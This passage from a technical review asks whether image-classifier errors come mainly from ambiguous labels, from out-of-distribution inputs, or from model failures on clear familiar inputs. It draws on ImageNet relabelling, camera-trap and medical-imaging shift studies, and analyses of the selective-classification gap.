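The group then relabelled the whole validation set, using seven trained annotators who had help from model predictions and reference sites for identifying wildlife. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 33.3% of the images show more than one class. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing on the class list.

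People often call all of this "label noise" or "ambiguity", but it covers four different problems:

| Problem | Example | What would fix it | Does it support the position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects in one image | A desk with a keyboard and a phone, labelled "computer mouse" | Accepting any object shown | Only if the test accepts a single label |
| Overlapping classes | A laptop, which is also a "notebook computer" | Merging the classes | Only if the test treats them as different |
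| Plain labelling mistake | A suspension bridge labelled "pier" | Correcting the label | No |
| Real ambiguity | White cream on skin that could be sunscreen or body paint | Nothing in the image | Yes |

The first problem is the most common. For a picture of a cluttered desk, the recorded label usually depends on which search query found the photograph. No classifier can predict that reliably, so the resulting error acts like Bayes error in a single-label test. But people agree about what is on the desk, and the error disappears once the test accepts any correct answer. On images whose original label was valid, with any correct class accepted, EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 96.7% on images with several classes and 96.9% on images with one.

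Accepting any correct answer can also hide failures, because in an image with several objects the model only has to recognise the easiest one. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8% when images were cropped to contain exactly one labelled object each. Part of that drop is probably because the crops differ from the full photographs the model was trained on.

Overlapping classes work in much the same way. A perfect classifier would have to guess between "laptop" and "notebook computer", but only because the class list contains both.

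Other labels are simply wrong. One snake in the validation set was labeled as a Saharan species, but the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which showed that it was a sidewinder. A model that answers "sidewinder" is marked wrong because the label is incorrect rather than because the image is ambiguous.

Of the four, only real ambiguity fully supports the position, but none of these ImageNet reviews gives a separate figure for it.

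### How recent models do on corrected labels

The new labels show where strong models still make errors. The last column of the table is derived from the accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for each group of images. All figures exclude images that contain nothing on the class list.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Share of remaining errors on images whose original label was wrong |
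|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 46% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 47% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 59% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026, and DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are image models from 2025. The older, specialised EVA-02 still outperforms all three on this task.

Images with a wrong original label make up only 8.6% of those in the table, yet they account for two thirds of EVA-02's errors. More accurate models make a larger share of their errors on these images, so a version of the position holds up well here. But a wrong original label doesn't make the correct one uncertain.

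EVA-02 does so badly on these images, even when the test uses the corrected labels, partly because it learned ImageNet's mistakes. Its accuracies imply that it gave the old, wrong label on at least about a third of them. If the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake, a model trained on those labels will repeat the mistakes. Such errors are not part of the Bayes error, because better training labels could remove them.

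Another reason is that some corrected labels are also wrong. In an earlier study of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to recheck the images whose labels they had changed. The annotators saw the old label, the new label and two models' predictions without knowing which was which. Where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. These changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these images from 34% to 55%. Seeing the model's answer may have influenced the annotators, but the size of the increase suggests that many of the errors in the table are not real errors.

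About 890 of EVA-02's errors, or about a fifth, are harder to blame on labels because the images show a single class and have the same label in both versions. These images are the least likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, although two matching labels don't guarantee that an image is clear.

GPT-5.4 got 19% of the same group wrong. Some of these errors may come from ImageNet's class names, which often don't match the pictures. For example, the class "tiger cat" contains tabby cats, oncillas (small wild cats) and tigers. A model can learn such conventions from ImageNet's training images but not from the class names.

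### Whether ambiguity is more common among difficult images

If ambiguity causes most errors, it should be more common among the images that models get wrong than among images in general. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff et al., 2021) comes closest to testing this directly.

One paper tested 11 very different models on the ImageNet validation set. At least 10 of them classified 46.0% of the images correctly, and at least 10 misclassified another 11.5%. The models were more divided on the remaining 42.5%, the "in-between" images. A reviewer of the paper suggested that ambiguous labels might explain this disagreement.

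To check, Meding and colleagues used data from an earlier search for label errors. An automated method had flagged 5,440 validation images as possibly mislabelled, and five people had looked at each one. An image counted as ambiguous if at least one of the five disagreed with the others. By this measure, 9% of the in-between images were ambiguous, compared with 8.8% of the whole validation set.

The two rates are almost equal, so ambiguity doesn't explain why models differ on these images. However, Meding and colleagues point out that the automated method may have missed some ambiguous images. They therefore looked at another dataset, in which four people had classified 607 of the in-between images without any automated selection. All four agreed on 85% of them, which suggests the disagreement rate is above 9%, but there is no comparable figure for other images.

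The bigger limitation is that the test leaves out the images that nearly every model gets wrong. These images matter more to the limit argument, which is about the errors that remain when models are good. The 8.8% for the whole set is an average over easy, in-between and impossible images, so ambiguity could still be common among the impossible ones.

A separate experiment does cover the impossible images. Eight people answered questions about 100 images of each kind. Average model accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. It was 61% on images that showed their objects normally and 34% on images that showed them very oddly. The first result fits the problem of several objects in one image. The second could reflect unfamiliar appearances rather than ambiguity.

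Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, offer more favourable evidence. They ran a contest in which participants searched a large image collection for labels that a classifier had probably got wrong. Participants submitted 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, and groups of raters judged whether each label applied. The raters reached no clear verdict on 4,104 pairs (38%).

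The share was 87% for "coach" and 52% for "bird", but 8% for "chopsticks". Many of these disagreements were about what the label meant, such as whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird. The contest shows that ambiguity can be very common among suspected errors when the classes are vague. But participants chose the images because they looked difficult, and the study gives no rate for ordinary images. Even in this selection, 62% of the cases had a clear answer.

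### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

An ambiguous image should be hard for people to classify as well as for networks. If ambiguity caused most of a network's errors, people should also tend to misclassify those images.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested this with CIFAR-N, which adds three human labels to each CIFAR-10 training image. They trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 of these images, using the human labels, and tested them on the other 10,000. The human labels matched the original CIFAR-10 labels about 82% of the time, and the classifiers' predictions matched them 84.5% to 90.0% of the time.

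The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, but people made noticeably different ones. This held when the researchers trained classifiers on different people's labels or used different network designs. Peychev and colleagues cite a similar result from a 16-class version of ImageNet, where networks' errors matched one another closely but matched people's errors barely more often than by chance.

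This is weaker evidence against ambiguity than it seems, because people's mistakes didn't match one another very well either. The dataset was fairly easy, yet 18% of the human labels were wrong, so many of the mistakes were probably slips or careless answers, and there is no reason to expect a network to make the same ones.

Liu and colleagues grouped the images by the classifiers' softmax response. As softmax response increased, the classifiers' accuracy rose with a slope of 1.00, while human accuracy rose with a slope of only 0.11. People were more accurate than the classifiers on the images where the classifiers had low confidence.

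People did better than the networks on those images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images were mostly ambiguous. People should do as badly as networks on truly ambiguous images, so some of the networks' errors must have been avoidable.

The results were different when the images were grouped by how difficult people found them. Both people and classifiers were less accurate on images that people disagreed about or took longer to label. Ambiguity is a natural explanation, although small or blurred objects could have the same effect without making the label truly uncertain.

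The two results are compatible if ambiguous images are difficult for everyone, but other images are also difficult for networks. However, these classifiers were wrong on at least 10% of the images, partly because they were trained on unreliable labels. They were far from the limit at which ambiguity should cause most errors, according to the argument.

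## The case that errors come mainly from out-of-distribution inputs

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 take their test images from the same sources as their training images. Classifiers in use often receive images from other sources, for example after a hospital replaces its scanner or an ecologist puts a camera in a new forest. Researchers who blame out-of-distribution inputs argue that most errors happen on such images, which a radiologist or an ecologist would often find clear, and that ordinary benchmarks miss these errors.

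*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of 47,279 wildlife photographs from Parks Canada. The best network classified 95.6% of photographs correctly at the camera locations in its training data, but only 68.7% at other locations. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a network can use the background to guess the animal, which works on test photographs from the same camera but not on those from other locations.

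*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had checked their models on outside data.

### When the class is new

Every answer to a new-class input is wrong, so the share of errors that come from new classes depends on how common such inputs are and how accurate the classifier is on the rest. If new classes make up a fraction q of all inputs and the error rate on familiar inputs is e, then

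share of errors from new classes = q / (q + e(1 − q))

A classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar inputs gets 10% of them wrong, and it gets every input from a new class wrong. If 1% of 1,000 inputs belong to new classes, it makes 99 errors on the 990 familiar inputs and 10 on the new-class inputs, so new classes account for 9% of the errors. If 20% belong to new classes, they account for 200 of 280 errors, or 71%.

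| Inputs from new classes | Share of errors, 90% accurate classifier | Share of errors, 99% accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

The argument about the Bayes error supports the opposite conclusion when applied to the errors in the last column. Better training on familiar inputs removes other errors but none of these, so a growing share of the remaining errors comes from new classes.

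Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study the same kind of mixture and count every answer to a new-class input as a loss. They point out that engineers can choose how heavily to penalise such answers, but can't control how common new-class inputs are and usually know little about their frequency.

One wildlife dataset allows a rough estimate of the share of errors that come from out-of-distribution inputs. In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped images from camera traps in three regions of Japan, mostly taken at night in infrared. Five species had enough images to serve as known classes. Another 389 images show other species, such as badgers and foxes, and 349 show no animal. Leaving out the images that experts couldn't identify, about 6% have no correct answer among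 the five species. If a classifier were 90% accurate on those five species, the images with no correct answer would make up 39% of all its errors.

That figure depends on the class list as well as the network. Adding a class for empty images would make 349 of the 738 familiar inputs rather than new-class ones.

### When only the appearance changes

When a shift changes only how a familiar class looks, it doesn't cause every error on the shifted images, because the network would have misclassified some of them anyway. A simple estimate of the share of errors due to the shift is the increase in the error rate divided by the new error rate.

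Mucsányi and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. An ordinary network classified 78.5% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 27% at the second-mildest level and to below 25% at the most severe. If the 27% is in percentage points, the error rate at the second-mildest level was 48.5%, up from 21.5% on clean images. If it is a relative drop, the error rate was about 43%. Either way, the corruption caused about half of the errors at this mild level.

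Natural shifts can have larger effects. The table adds four cases to the Parks Canada result. The second wildlife result comes from *WildIng* (Santamaria and Isaza, 2026), the prostate result from *Finding Holes*, the trauma result from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, and the Parkinson's result from *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*. A false alarm is a negative case that the model marks as positive.

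| Task | What changed | Error rate before | Error rate after | Share due to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wildlife | New camera locations | 4.4% | 31.3% | 86% |
| African wildlife | Photographs from America | 15.2% | 83.8% | 82% |
| Prostate tissue, false alarms | Other hospitals | 7% | 30% | 77% |
| Trauma scans, false alarms | Older patients | 6% | 30% | 80% |
| Parkinson's disease, brain scans | Another hospital | 3.6% | 1.8% | None |

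These shares are rough, because a new site can differ in more than appearance. Africa and America have largely different animals, so some of the errors in the second row probably involve new classes. A new hospital may also have harder cases or label them differently.

In both medical examples with false alarms, the models still found nearly as many of the positive cases as before, or slightly more. This suggests that the shift moved the scores relative to a fixed threshold. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, found a more extreme case. With a threshold chosen on the original dataset, their four models correctly classified 48% to 53% of benign slides from that dataset, but only 0% to 7% of those from a second hospital. The AUROC for separating benign, atypical and malignant slides fell much less, from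 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86.

Unclear labels probably don't explain these false alarms, because a pathologist chose each slide at the second hospital to show a single type of lesion. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the false alarms to differences in how the hospitals produced the images. If so, a new threshold might prevent many of the errors even if the network learned nothing more about tissue.

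On the original dataset, by contrast, all four models misclassified 40% of the atypical slides, compared with 6% of the benign ones. Pathologists also find atypical lesions difficult. In an earlier study, they agreed with a reference diagnosis in about half of such cases, compared with more than nine in ten for invasive cancer. Ambiguity may therefore explain many of the models' errors on the original slides, while the change of hospital explains the extra false alarms.

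Scanning the same tissue on several machines gives a cleaner test because the correct label stays the same. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and the dataset in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers 91 scanner-stain combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides in which AUROC stayed largely stable across scanners but calibration shifted. A change in appearance alone can make a model's probabilities wrong while mostly preserving its ranking of cases.

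Other models perform well at new sites. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a meta-analysis of models that predict a tumour mutation from brain scans, found no significant difference between internal and external results. Sensitivity was 0.86 internally and 0.83 externally, and specificity was 0.82 and 0.80.

In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), several networks did equally well on internal test images but differed on external ones. The network with the best validation accuracy generalised worst, while ViT-L/16 lost almost no accuracy. The external images must therefore have contained enough information to classify most of them, so the other networks' extra errors were largely avoidable.

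### Rare inputs and where to draw the line

The model in the trauma example may well have been trained on a few older patients. What caused its errors therefore depends on whether older patients' scans count as out-of-distribution.

Weiss and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if the training data represented it too poorly for the network to generalise well to it. This fits the trauma case, but it risks making the position true by definition. If the only evidence of poor representation is the network's mistake, every error on a clear image counts as an out-of-distribution error.

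A definition based on the number of training examples avoids this but needs a cut-off. In the Parks Canada study, the network recognised 97.1% of animals from classes with more than 1,000 training images, but only 75.0% from classes with fewer than 500. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test photographs show the rarer animals and 900 show the common ones. The network would make about 25 errors on the rare animals and 26 on the common ones. Out-of-distribution inputs would then account for about half of the errors if the cut-off classed the rare animals as out-of-distribution, and for none if it didn't.

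Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, replace the yes-or-no choice with a calculation. They construct a "shared" distribution that favours inputs common in both the training data and the new data. They then split the increase in error into three parts:

- familiar but difficult inputs become more common, measured by going from the training distribution to the shared one;
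- the relationship between inputs and labels changes, measured within the shared distribution;
- inputs that were rare or absent in training appear, measured by going from the shared distribution to the new one.

Suppose older patients make up 5% of a training set and 40% of the patients at a new hospital. The model is wrong on 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones at both places. Its overall error rate rises from 6.25% to 15%, an increase of 8.75 percentage points. The relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, so the increase falls entirely under the first and last parts. How it divides between them depends on the shared distribution:

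| What counts as shared | Increase from familiar but difficult inputs | Increase from rare or absent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups whose frequencies differ by a factor of 10 or less | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Every group, with weights that fall gradually as the frequencies diverge | 1.4 points | 7.3 points |
| Groups whose frequencies differ by a factor of 5 or less | −1.3 points | 10.0 points |

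Older patients are eight times as common at the new hospital, so they count as shared under the first rule but not under the last. The value under the last rule is negative because the shared group contains only younger patients, who are easier to classify.

Cai and colleagues prefer gradual weights because a cut-off is arbitrary. They found that different choices led to similar qualitative conclusions in their experiments, but warn that the division between the two kinds of input may not be meaningful. In the example, all three rows describe the same patients and the same mistakes.

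In practice, it matters more whether extra training examples remove the errors. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a large collection of biological data, at 546 camera traps. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them but between 50% and 80% at another 162. For 20 traps, they trained the model further on labelled photographs from each trap and tested it on that trap's photographs from the following period.

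Ordinary training on the local photographs lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. A method that changed fewer of the model's parameters and corrected for the imbalance between common and rare species raised it to 82.2%, so the local examples removed about a quarter of the original errors. Jeon and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to having few, unbalanced examples and to changes in the animals and backgrounds from one period to the next. So when added data doesn't help, the labels aren't necessarily ambiguous.

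### When a shift makes the label ambiguous

The main objection to blaming errors on unfamiliar appearance is that a shift such as blur can also erase the details that made the label clear, which raises the Bayes error. The drop in accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images combines both effects, so it can't show how many of the extra errors were avoidable.

Conversely, a tightly cropped photograph can be ambiguous without being out-of-distribution. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) uses cropping to remove information without adding artefacts that might make an image out-of-distribution.

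Human labels can help separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, provided that people see the shifted image rather than the original. If nearly everyone gives the correct label and the network doesn't, the correct class is still clear and the network has failed on an unfamiliar appearance. If people disagree about the class, the image may have become ambiguous. Labels for the original image would show how much of that disagreement existed before the shift.

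Inoshita and colleagues collected this kind of evidence for natural shifts. Two experts independently labelled 1,000 images from two of the regions, Wakayama and Shizuoka. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also trained a classifier on two regions at a time and tested it on the third.

| | Wakayama | Shizuoka |
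|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts (kappa) | 0.690 | 0.666 |
| Classifier accuracy when the region was new | 59.3% | 81.6% |

The experts agreed slightly more in Wakayama, but they should have agreed less if ambiguity explained the low accuracy there. A classifier built on a different pretrained network, DINOv2, reached 80.3% in Wakayama, so at least half of the original classifier's errors there were avoidable. Inoshita and colleagues call the regional gap "data-inherent" because it remained with every network they tried. They may be right about the gap, but most of the errors were not inherent in the data.

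Ambiguity may cause a larger share of the errors at one site in Wakayama, a field where the experts' agreement was only 0.396. Accuracy was also lowest there, at 47.2%, in a separate test that held out one Wakayama site at a time. The comparison is imperfect because most of the experts' disagreements were about whether an image was identifiable, while the accuracy figures cover only the five known species. When both experts named a species, they chose the same one 94.8% of the time.

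*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared people and networks on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures or covering it with stickers. In 11,400 trials, 19 people saw distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and chose one of 16 broad classes for each image. The best networks did about as well as the best people on three distortions and much better on the other three, so a person's mistake doesn't prove that the image lacks the information needed to classify it.

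To find out how much information survived, Li and colleagues trained a network further on images with the same distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

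The average error rate fell from 43% to 12%. Since no classifier can do better than the Bayes error, ambiguity can account for at most 12 of the original 43 percentage points. The rest, nearly three quarters of the errors, came from unfamiliarity with the distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relies on cues that people don't use, so some of these images could still be ambiguous to a person.

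The result doesn't directly apply to blur, which removes different information. Li and colleagues also point out that blur and noise are common in the web collections used to train newer models. A blurred photograph may therefore be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet but in-distribution for a newer one, though it is equally ambiguous for both.

Even a new test set of ordinary photographs can differ from the original in how clear its labels are. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later test set meant to replicate the original. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of this drop to a higher share of images that show several classes.

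Label problems don't explain every such drop. ObjectNet is another test set of everyday objects. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites a review of ObjectNet's labels that found possible errors. Accuracy still dropped substantially after the reviewer accounted for them.

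## The case that errors come mainly from the model's failures on clear, familiar inputs

A network can also misclassify an image that people agree about and that resembles many of its training images. On this third view, the error occurs because the network has put the boundary between two classes in the wrong place. In the ImageNet review by Vasudevan and colleagues, about 40% of a strong model's confirmed mistakes were obvious ones, and the photographs came from the same source as the training data.

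### The model's boundary and the true overlap

A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which its two highest class probabilities are equal. Two classes overlap where an input has a real chance of belonging to either, and this overlap depends only on the inputs and their true label probabilities, not on the network. If the network's boundary runs through a region where every label is clear, the network misclassifies every input between its boundary and the correct one.

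In the earlier number-line example, the classes don't overlap, yet the best linear classifier gets 30% of the inputs wrong. Training with cross-entropy gives a worse one. Because the "yes" region (3 to 7) is exactly in the middle of the line (0 to 10), cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives "no" a probability of 0.6 for every input. It then gets 40% of the inputs wrong, however much data it is trained on.

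That classifier has a softmax response of 0.6 on every input and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Anyone who read the score as aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that every label is ambiguous, although none is.

The softmax response is closely tied to the model's own boundary. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, derives a lower limit for it. If an image's features lie at least a distance δ from the nearest boundary, then

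softmax response ≥ exp(ρδ) / (exp(ρδ) + n − 1)

Here n is the number of classes and ρ is the smallest distance between the last-layer weight vectors of any two classes. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.876 and the average distance to the boundaries is 5. Any image at least 5.07 from a boundary therefore gets a softmax response of at least 90%. A similar upper bound means that an image within 0.42 of a boundary gets at most 60%.

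This derivation does not use the true labels. A clear image gets a high softmax response if the model places it far inside the wrong class's region, and a low one if the model places it near the decision boundary.

### Splitting the error rate exactly

With two classes, we can divide a classifier's error rate into Bayes error and excess error input by input. Let m be the larger of the two true label probabilities for an input, and let q be the true probability of the class that the classifier chooses. The chance of an error on that input is 1 − q, so

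error rate = mean of (1 − m) + mean of (m − q)

The first mean is the Bayes error and the second is the excess error. The excess at each input is the probability of the more likely class minus that of the chosen class, so it is zero wherever the classifier chooses the more likely class.

Suppose a classifier has to tell 4s from 9s and receives these three marks:

| Input | True probability of 4 | Choice | Chance of error | Bayes error | Excess error |
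|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear mark | 0.60 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Very unclear mark | 0.55 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Clear 4 | 0.98 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Mean | | | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The classifier chooses the less likely class on both the second and third marks, but nearly all the excess error comes from the third. That choice adds 2m − 1 to the error rate, where m is the probability of the more likely class. This is close to 0 when the label is ambiguous and close to 1 when it is clear, so a misplaced boundary causes most of its excess error on clear inputs.

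How much each kind of input contributes to the total error depends on how common it is. Suppose a test set has 100 marks like the first, 20 like the second, 30 like the third, and 850 perfectly clear digits that the classifier gets right. We would expect about 80 errors, with about 50 from Bayes error and 31 from excess error. Ambiguity would then account for most of the errors, even though the classifier also gets 30 clear digits wrong.

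The excess error includes failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as a drawing of a dog, as well as on familiar ones, such as an ordinary photograph. A large excess error alone therefore doesn't show that most errors come from clear, familiar inputs. The identity also requires true label probabilities, which don't exist for inputs from new classes.

Nobody knows these probabilities for most real images. But when two models are tested on the same inputs, as with the distorted photographs of Li and colleagues, the worse model's excess error is at least the difference between the two error rates.

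### The gap to a perfect selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot ask why selective classifiers fall short of a perfect one, which would answer all the inputs it gets right before any it gets wrong. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the perfect version is 100% accurate at any coverage up to a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy is a/c. If the classifier has 80% accuracy, the perfect version is 100% accurate at coverages up to 80% and 89% accurate at a coverage of 90%. The gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the system's actual accuracy.

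They list five sources of the gap:

| Source | What it covers | A remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Ambiguous labels among the answered inputs | Collecting repeated labels |
| Approximation error | A model too weak to match the best classifier | A larger model |
| Ranking error | A confidence score that orders the inputs badly | An ensemble, or a score based on features |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More validation data |
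| Optimisation and shift | Imperfect training, or test data unlike the training data | Adapting the model to the new data |

Ambiguity creates a gap because the perfect version would require knowing in advance how each uncertain label will turn out. Suppose every input has two possible labels, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the classifier always chooses the likelier one. Its accuracy is then 60% at every coverage. At 60% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 40 percentage points, all of it due to ambiguity.

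The gap differs from the error rate, though. A classifier that gets 30% of inputs wrong has no gap if it gives those inputs the lowest scores. A source that widens the gap may therefore make errors harder to detect without causing more of them.

### A problem with the approximation term

The published formula for the approximation error doesn't measure the third explanation, although it appears to. For two classes, Rabanser and Papernot define the error as the average of |η_h − η| over the answered inputs, where η is the true probability of class 1 and η_h is the true probability of the class the classifier chose (called q above). The difference is zero whenever the classifier chooses class 1, even if that choice is a bad one.

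| True probability of class 1 | Class chosen | Best choice? | Published term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | No | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0 | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An optimal classifier gets an approximation error of 0.90 in the second row, while a classifier that makes a serious mistake gets zero in the third.

The extended proof in the appendix doesn't fix this. It starts from the average difference between η_h and an indicator that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That average is always zero, because η_h is by definition the probability of a correct answer. The proof then splits the difference into two parts and assumes that one of them, |η − indicator|, is never larger than the Bayes error at that input. This fails when, for example, η is 0.95 and the answer is wrong, because |η − indicator| is then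 0.95 and the Bayes error is only 0.05.

The theorem says the gap is at most the sum of the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms, but this can be false under the published definitions. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.05 on every input and the classifier always chooses it. The classifier is then 5% accurate at every coverage. At 5% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 0.95. The Bayes term is 0.05 and the other two are zero, so their sum is only 0.05.

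Replacing the approximation term with the excess error on the answered inputs fixes the bound. Bayes error and excess error then add up to the system's error rate on those inputs, and the gap can't exceed that rate because the ideal accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the example, the sum becomes 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95.

But the corrected bound holds without the ranking term, which overlaps with the other two. A confident mistake on a clear input can count both as excess error and as ranking error. Treating the terms as shares of an "error budget", as the paper proposes, would therefore count some failures twice. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that interactions between the terms make it hard to attribute the gap to a single source.

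Their experiments don't depend on the formula, since they measure the gap directly.

### Varying capacity, noise and shift

The experiments summarise the gap as the area between the ideal and actual accuracy curves over all coverages. In his thesis, Rabanser gives these areas for three networks on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Softmax response | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
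| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

All three networks had the same training and test images, so the drop from 0.086 to 0.033 must come from differences between the networks, not from ambiguity or unfamiliarity. Part of the drop may reflect higher accuracy, because the area tends to shrink as errors become rarer. Even a random score would have an area of 0.35 at 50% accuracy but only 0.18 at 80%.

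Switching from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50 made almost no difference, so a larger network doesn't always help. Ensembles reduced the area by another 16% to 21% for these two networks, which means at least that much of their gap was avoidable. Temperature scaling cut the small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but left its gap almost unchanged.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of Google language models from 2025, on multiple-choice questions. The larger model raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and from 56.2% to 68.9% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Since both models answered the same questions, at least 37% of the smaller model's errors on MMLU and 29% on ARC-Challenge were excess error. But we can't tell how many of these questions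 were familiar, because a small model may also fail on facts that were rare in its training data.

To vary label noise, they used two moons, an artificial dataset in which each class is a crescent of points and the two crescents interlock. Adding noise spread the crescents into each other and widened the gap. The gap also widened on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they tested networks on the images people had labelled least consistently.

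On MMLU, the smaller Gemma model had a gap of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions, 0.107 on all of them and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. A random score's gap can't exceed 0.37 at any accuracy, so the softmax response did little to separate right from wrong answers in the noisiest quarter. But Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. A question with a clear answer that language models tend to get wrong could therefore count as noisy, and some of the 0.316 may come from the model's failures on clear questions.

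Shift also had a large effect. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, Rabanser reports that the area rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. Some corruptions, such as blur, can also make the label ambiguous, so the two-moons data gives a cleaner test. Rotating, shearing or moving all the points doesn't change their labels, and a classifier given the transformation could undo it, so the Bayes error stays the same. The gap still widened under these shifts.

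These experiments show that weak models, ambiguous labels and shifted data can each widen the gap, but not which matters most in practice, because the researchers chose how much to vary each one. For example, capacity will look important in a comparison between a tiny network and a ResNet-18, but not in one between two strong networks.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this predictor added little to the information in the softmax response. It added much more on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models. The features can therefore contain information about likely mistakes that the softmax response lacks.

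### Sorting uncertain inputs by their neighbours

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, use a network's features to sort uncertain inputs into categories. They estimate how densely several groups of earlier examples surround each new input in feature space. One group is the whole training set, and the others are subsets of a separate validation set, divided by true class and predicted class.

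Write D(a→b) for the density, around the new input, of validation examples that belong to class a and that the network classified as b. If the network predicts class k for the new input, its three scores are:

- **Out-of-distribution score:** 1 divided by the density of the training examples. It is high when the input resembles little in the training set.
- **Boundary score:** the sum of D(c→c) over every class c other than k. It is high when the input lies near correctly classified examples of other classes.
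- **Misclassification score:** the sum of D(c→k) over every class c other than k. It is high when the input lies near examples that the network wrongly classified as k.

An input counts as out-of-distribution if the training density around it is lower than around any training example. The remaining two categories can overlap, and an uncertain input that fits none of the three falls under "other".

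The third score matters most here because it is meant to flag familiar inputs that the network tends to misclassify. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the two-moons data called Two-Smiles. They added a small cluster of points beyond each crescent, gave the two clusters different labels, and arranged them so that no straight line could separate the classes. The training data included both clusters, so their points were familiar, and each cluster had a single label.

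A linear classifier misclassified both clusters, and the method correctly placed them in the misclassification category. The clusters lie well away from the crescents' meeting point, so moving the line slightly wouldn't correct the errors. The classifier would need different features or a different form. These errors fit the third explanation, although Sun and colleagues built the dataset to produce them.

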